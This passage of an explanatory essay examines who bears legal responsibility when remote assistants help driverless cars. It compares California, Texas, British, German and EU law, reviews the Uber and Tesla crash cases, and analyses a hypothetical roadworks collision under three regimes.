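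It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong. They may have blamed the machine less because they think a machine can't be guilty, which is close to Sparrow's view. That would be a reasonable opinion about the car, but it would not excuse the company that built it. Separate ratings of the car, its developer and its human driver would show whether people make this distinction.

What people call the AI could also change whom they blame. People who think of it as a tool may blame the user for using it badly, while those who think of it as a teammate may blame it as they would a colleague, and so blame the operator or the company less. Cooke's first drone experiment varied what participants believed about their pilot, but the participants were not judging who was to blame for an accident.

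To measure whether calling an AI a "teammate" instead of a "tool" changes blame, researchers could give two groups accident reports that differ only in that word. Participants should rate the operator, the AI and the company separately instead of dividing 100 points among them. With a fixed total, raising the AI's share from 10 to 30 would take 20 points from the others, even if participants blamed them just as much. If the ratings did differ, that would show that the word affected people's judgment. The operator would still deserve the same blame in both versions, having had the same screen and the same few seconds.

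## How the law divides duties among developer, company and operator

Courts and regulators decide separately who broke a traffic rule, who had a duty to keep the service safe, and who pays the injured person. The answers can differ. For example, a court may convict an operator of a crime while the operator's employer pays the damages.

Legislators wrote most traffic law for a person behind a steering wheel. A law on driverless cars therefore has to define who takes that person's place, and whether someone who helps the car remotely by answering a question counts as driving.

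### California: drivers and advisers

California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the automated system to engage. In a robotaxi, the operator is probably the company and is unlikely to be a remote assistant who joins mid-trip.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They include standards for remote staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A January draft, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), defines a driver as a natural person who drives the vehicle or physically controls it outside autonomous mode. Under this wording, a remote assistant whose advice the software follows is not a driver, because the car stays in autonomous mode throughout.

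GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces a further law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Together, the rules and the law treat the two jobs as follows:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Gives information, advice or a new goal |
| Licence under the DMV rules | Right class, held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
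| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| From July 2028 | Must be in the US, with a licence valid in California | No added rule on location or licence |

The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can currently run remote operations from abroad. SB 1246 will end this for remote drivers but not for remote assistants. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can continue working there, and Tesla's remote drivers already work in Texas and California, so the rule will change little at either company unless the company changes its practice.

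In June 2026, the bill would also have required assistants to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier version for putting the same requirements on two very different jobs. The final text drops the rule for assistants, though its opening findings still state that people who give a car "remote input" must be in the country, to reduce the risk of delay. The binding section mentions only drivers, and a court would normally follow that section over the findings.

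The licence requirement in that section is also open to argument. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of the bill's author, describes it as a US driver's licence. The statute requires a licence "valid for operation in California", which can sometimes include a foreign licence. The statute defines a remote driver in a different chapter, whose definitions apply only to that chapter, so a court may have to borrow the DMV's definition to apply the licence rule.

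A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the committee found no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles. The January draft requires companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers but not among assistants, who can also miss a pedestrian when tired.

### What California can penalise

Most of SB 1246 concerns cars that obstruct traffic. When a car crashes or blocks a road, the company must immediately send a technician authorized to move it. If many cars fail at once, the company must tell the city where they are. It must also have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for support, unless a wider telecommunications failure has cut off the car.

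That exception would have mattered in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. CBS News blamed a failed mobile network for the stopped cars, while Waymo blamed a backlog of requests. A network failure could excuse a company under the new law, but a backlog would not. The committee reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day and that one call from the city's dispatchers was on hold for 53 minutes. Senator Cortese's office described the stops as about 1,500 stalled vehicles, but one car can stop several times, and Infobae puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at about 1,200 cars.

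Cities can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician as the law requires, and for up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician, so a company might argue that a dispatcher who is still on hold has not yet made the request. The law also requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, which weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

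The fines go to the city, not to anyone the car has hurt. They do not cover the rule on where remote drivers work, so the DMV would be mainly responsible for enforcing it. The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation. Before April 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it rarely did because the step was so drastic.

Police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. The company then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The committee points out that the rules set no penalty for a notice and don't require the police to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore depends on the company to report its own violation.

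The new reports will fill part of the gap in the public record of remote driving. A company must report every time a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The reports will therefore include some successful rescues as well as failures. They will not show how often remote assistants are wrong, because a company need not report a stop if the car moves on after an assistant's answer.

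### Texas and the missing federal standard

Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, whether or not anyone is aboard. Under SB 2807, a 2025 law, companies have also needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026 to run driverless vehicles commercially. The company must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations also require emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders.

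The Texas approach makes one company responsible and lets it organise its own staff. This makes it easier to decide whom to cite when a car illegally passes a school bus, but it is less useful for establishing whether the company trained the assistant properly.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and states license drivers. A remote assistant fits neither category well because the assistant is a worker who acts as part of a vehicle's safety system. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance, including for latency. SB 1246 gives latency as a reason for keeping remote staff in the country but sets no limit in milliseconds, so a remote driver in Texas with a poor mobile connection would satisfy the bill. Requiring the car to slow or stop when measured latency exceeds a set limit would address the danger more directly than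 a rule about location.

A national standard could also displace some state rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered federal pre-emption when it reviewed an earlier version of SB 1246, but no court has yet ruled on whether federal law pre-empts the final version.

### Britain: a company answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May 2024, begins with a test of whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally with no one controlling it or monitoring it ready to intervene immediately in the driving. A robotaxi that is safe only while a remote operator stays ready to brake fails this test.

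Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The Act also provides for a *licensed operator*, which must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody aboard could take over. One company can hold both roles. If two companies hold them, they may dispute who is responsible for a crash in which an assistant gave a wrong answer and the software accepted it, because the assistant's mistake points to the operator and the software's mistake points to the developer.

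The *user-in-charge* is the person who sits in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. This person commits no offence through the way the car drives, but still has duties such as insuring it. This immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out.

A remote assistant cannot be a user-in-charge, because the Act requires that person to be in the vehicle. The assistant lacks the user-in-charge's immunity and has to argue that answering a question isn't driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that the companies running the service should face the sanctions instead.

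The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they need. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. A named individual at the company can be liable too. US prosecutors had to charge Cruise under a general law against false reports.

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to identify the software fault or employee that caused it. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

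Much of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026. No court has yet had to decide how the two companies' duties fit together.

### Germany: a supervisor whom the car must be able to refuse

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act on 28 July 2021 to allow cars without a driver in approved areas. Each car needs a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If the car cannot pass an obstacle under its normal rules, it can send the supervisor a possible way round and the data needed to judge it. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously.

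The Act also covers the supervisor's mistakes. The car must be able to check a manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies and, if the manoeuvre would endanger people, reject it and reach a minimal risk condition. German law requires this ability, which American companies describe as a feature of their design.

The Act divides the other duties between the manufacturer and the car's *keeper*, the person or company that runs the car at its own expense. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the car against hacking and offer training. The keeper must maintain the car and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. A robotaxi company that builds its own cars would have both sets of duties.

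The keeper is also liable, without proof of fault, for injuries the car causes, up to €10 million per accident when the car is driving autonomously. Above this limit, the injured person must prove that someone was at fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor, which protects an employee in that role from paying for a serious injury out of their salary.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 allows it in approved areas for a five-year trial period, and the person at the remote controls counts as the driver. Under ordinary German traffic law, an injured person can claim from a driver unless the driver shows that they were not at fault. A technical supervisor is not presumed to be at fault, so the claimant has to prove negligence. If an employee approves a manoeuvre as a supervisor and then starts driving the vehicle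 remotely, their legal position could therefore change within a minute. A log showing exactly when the employee took over would be important evidence.

### The European Union: oversight, machines and defects

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also calls for supervisors to remain aware of *automation bias*, its term for over-reliance. An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

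These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An AI component in a surgical robot could fall into the second group.

These provisions mostly don't apply to cars, which the AI Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Those rules, adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, allow a *remote intervention operator* to help a car but not to drive it. A robotaxi company therefore can't assume that it has to meet the AI Act's oversight article, or that meeting it would be enough.

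For other machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A remotely controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control or if it receives no confirming signal within a set time. The regulation leaves that time to the machine's design, so it is stricter about lost connections than slow ones. An autonomous mobile machine, such as a warehouse vehicle, must send its remote supervisor information about dangerous situations. The supervisor may start the machine, stop it or bring it to a safe state. The regulation excludes some household appliances, so the maker of a home humanoid must first determine whether the regulation covers it.

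The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, so two identical robotaxis could fall under different laws for years. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if they were careful. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this.

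The directive also covers a digital service, such as a live map, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Whether a human assistant's answer is part of such a service is untested. If it is, a wrong answer might count as a defect in the car. If it isn't, the injured person can still argue that safe software would have rejected the answer. The manufacturer could not reduce its payment merely because a third party's mistake had contributed to the harm. Each country's own law still governs claims based on an assistant's or operator's negligence. The European Commission proposed common rules for such claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

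### Two cases with a person inside the car

The best-known court outcomes concern a person in the driver's seat. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her correctly. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

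In 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to guard against operators' complacency. The criminal case therefore placed more of the responsibility on the operator than the safety investigation did, as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict. But Vasquez had a duty to watch and several seconds to act, so we can infer little from the case about an operator who had neither.

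A civil jury divided responsibility in the case of Naibel Benavides. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay, so its 33% share of the fault alone would be a poor guide to the financial risk. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the award could still change.

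In both cases, the person sat in the car with working pedals and a direct view of the road. A remote assistant may have only a few camera views and a yes-or-no question to answer. The cases show that a company can still be liable in a civil court when a human made a mistake, and that the human can still be guilty of a crime even if the company took poor precautions. They do not establish what care a remote assistant must take, or how much a company may rely on the assistant's answer.

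### One wrong answer under three regimes

Suppose an empty robotaxi stops at roadworks and prompts a remote assistant to confirm whether the lane ahead is clear. The assistant overlooks a pedestrian who is stepping round a barrier and answers "Yes". The software accepts the answer, and the car hits the pedestrian and breaks their leg. The losses total 200,000 in the local currency, of which 120,000 is for treatment and lost wages and 80,000 is for pain. A road contractor had also left the footpath badly marked.

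In California, SB 1246's licence rule would not apply even after July 2028, because the assistant was not driving. The pedestrian could sue the company for its employee's negligence, for a defective design, or both. If a jury put 75% of the fault on the company and 25% on the contractor, California's rules on shared fault would let the pedestrian collect the whole 120,000 from either of them, but only each one's share of the 80,000. The company might have to pay 120,000 + 60,000 = 180,000 at first, and could then try to recover part of it from the contractor.

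If the assistant works for an outside firm, the robotaxi company may argue that it is not responsible for the firm's mistake. The closest comparison may be a driver who waves another car forward into a collision, and American courts have disagreed about when that driver is liable. An assistant has a stronger duty to look than a passing driver, because answering the question is their job, but a court would still have to decide this.

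In Britain, if the car was driving itself, the pedestrian would claim from its insurer, which would have to pay the full 200,000 unless the pedestrian had also been careless. The insurer could then try to recover money from the operator, the developer or the contractor. The assistant's one answer looks more like advice than control, though an insurer might argue that the assistant had taken part in the driving. The regulator could separately examine whether the licensed operator trained the assistant properly and whether the car still passed the self-driving test.

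In Germany, the keeper's insurer would also pay without proof of fault, since 200,000 is far below the €10 million limit. The manufacturer would have to explain why the car failed to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre. If the car reached the market after 9 December 2026, the new product-liability rules could help the pedestrian obtain the software's records. The assistant faces a greater personal risk of prosecution in Germany, where the offence of negligently causing bodily injury is not limited to drivers.

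| | California | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands in for the driver | Probably the company, as operator | The self-driving entity and the licensed operator | The keeper, with a technical supervisor |
| Who is likely to pay first | The company or its insurer, after a claim | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer |
| What the pedestrian must prove | Negligence or a defect | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | That the car's operation caused the injury |
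| Main untested point | Whether the company answers for an outside firm's assistant | Whether an assistant's answer ever counts as driving | How good the car's check on its supervisor must be |

The biggest practical difference for the pedestrian is the evidence. In California, the claim may depend on what the assistant could see and how the software used the assistant's answer, and the company holds the records of both. In Britain and Germany, the insurer can pay before anyone resolves those questions. The dispute then moves to companies that can better afford it, although they may settle privately, without a public ruling on what the assistant should have done.
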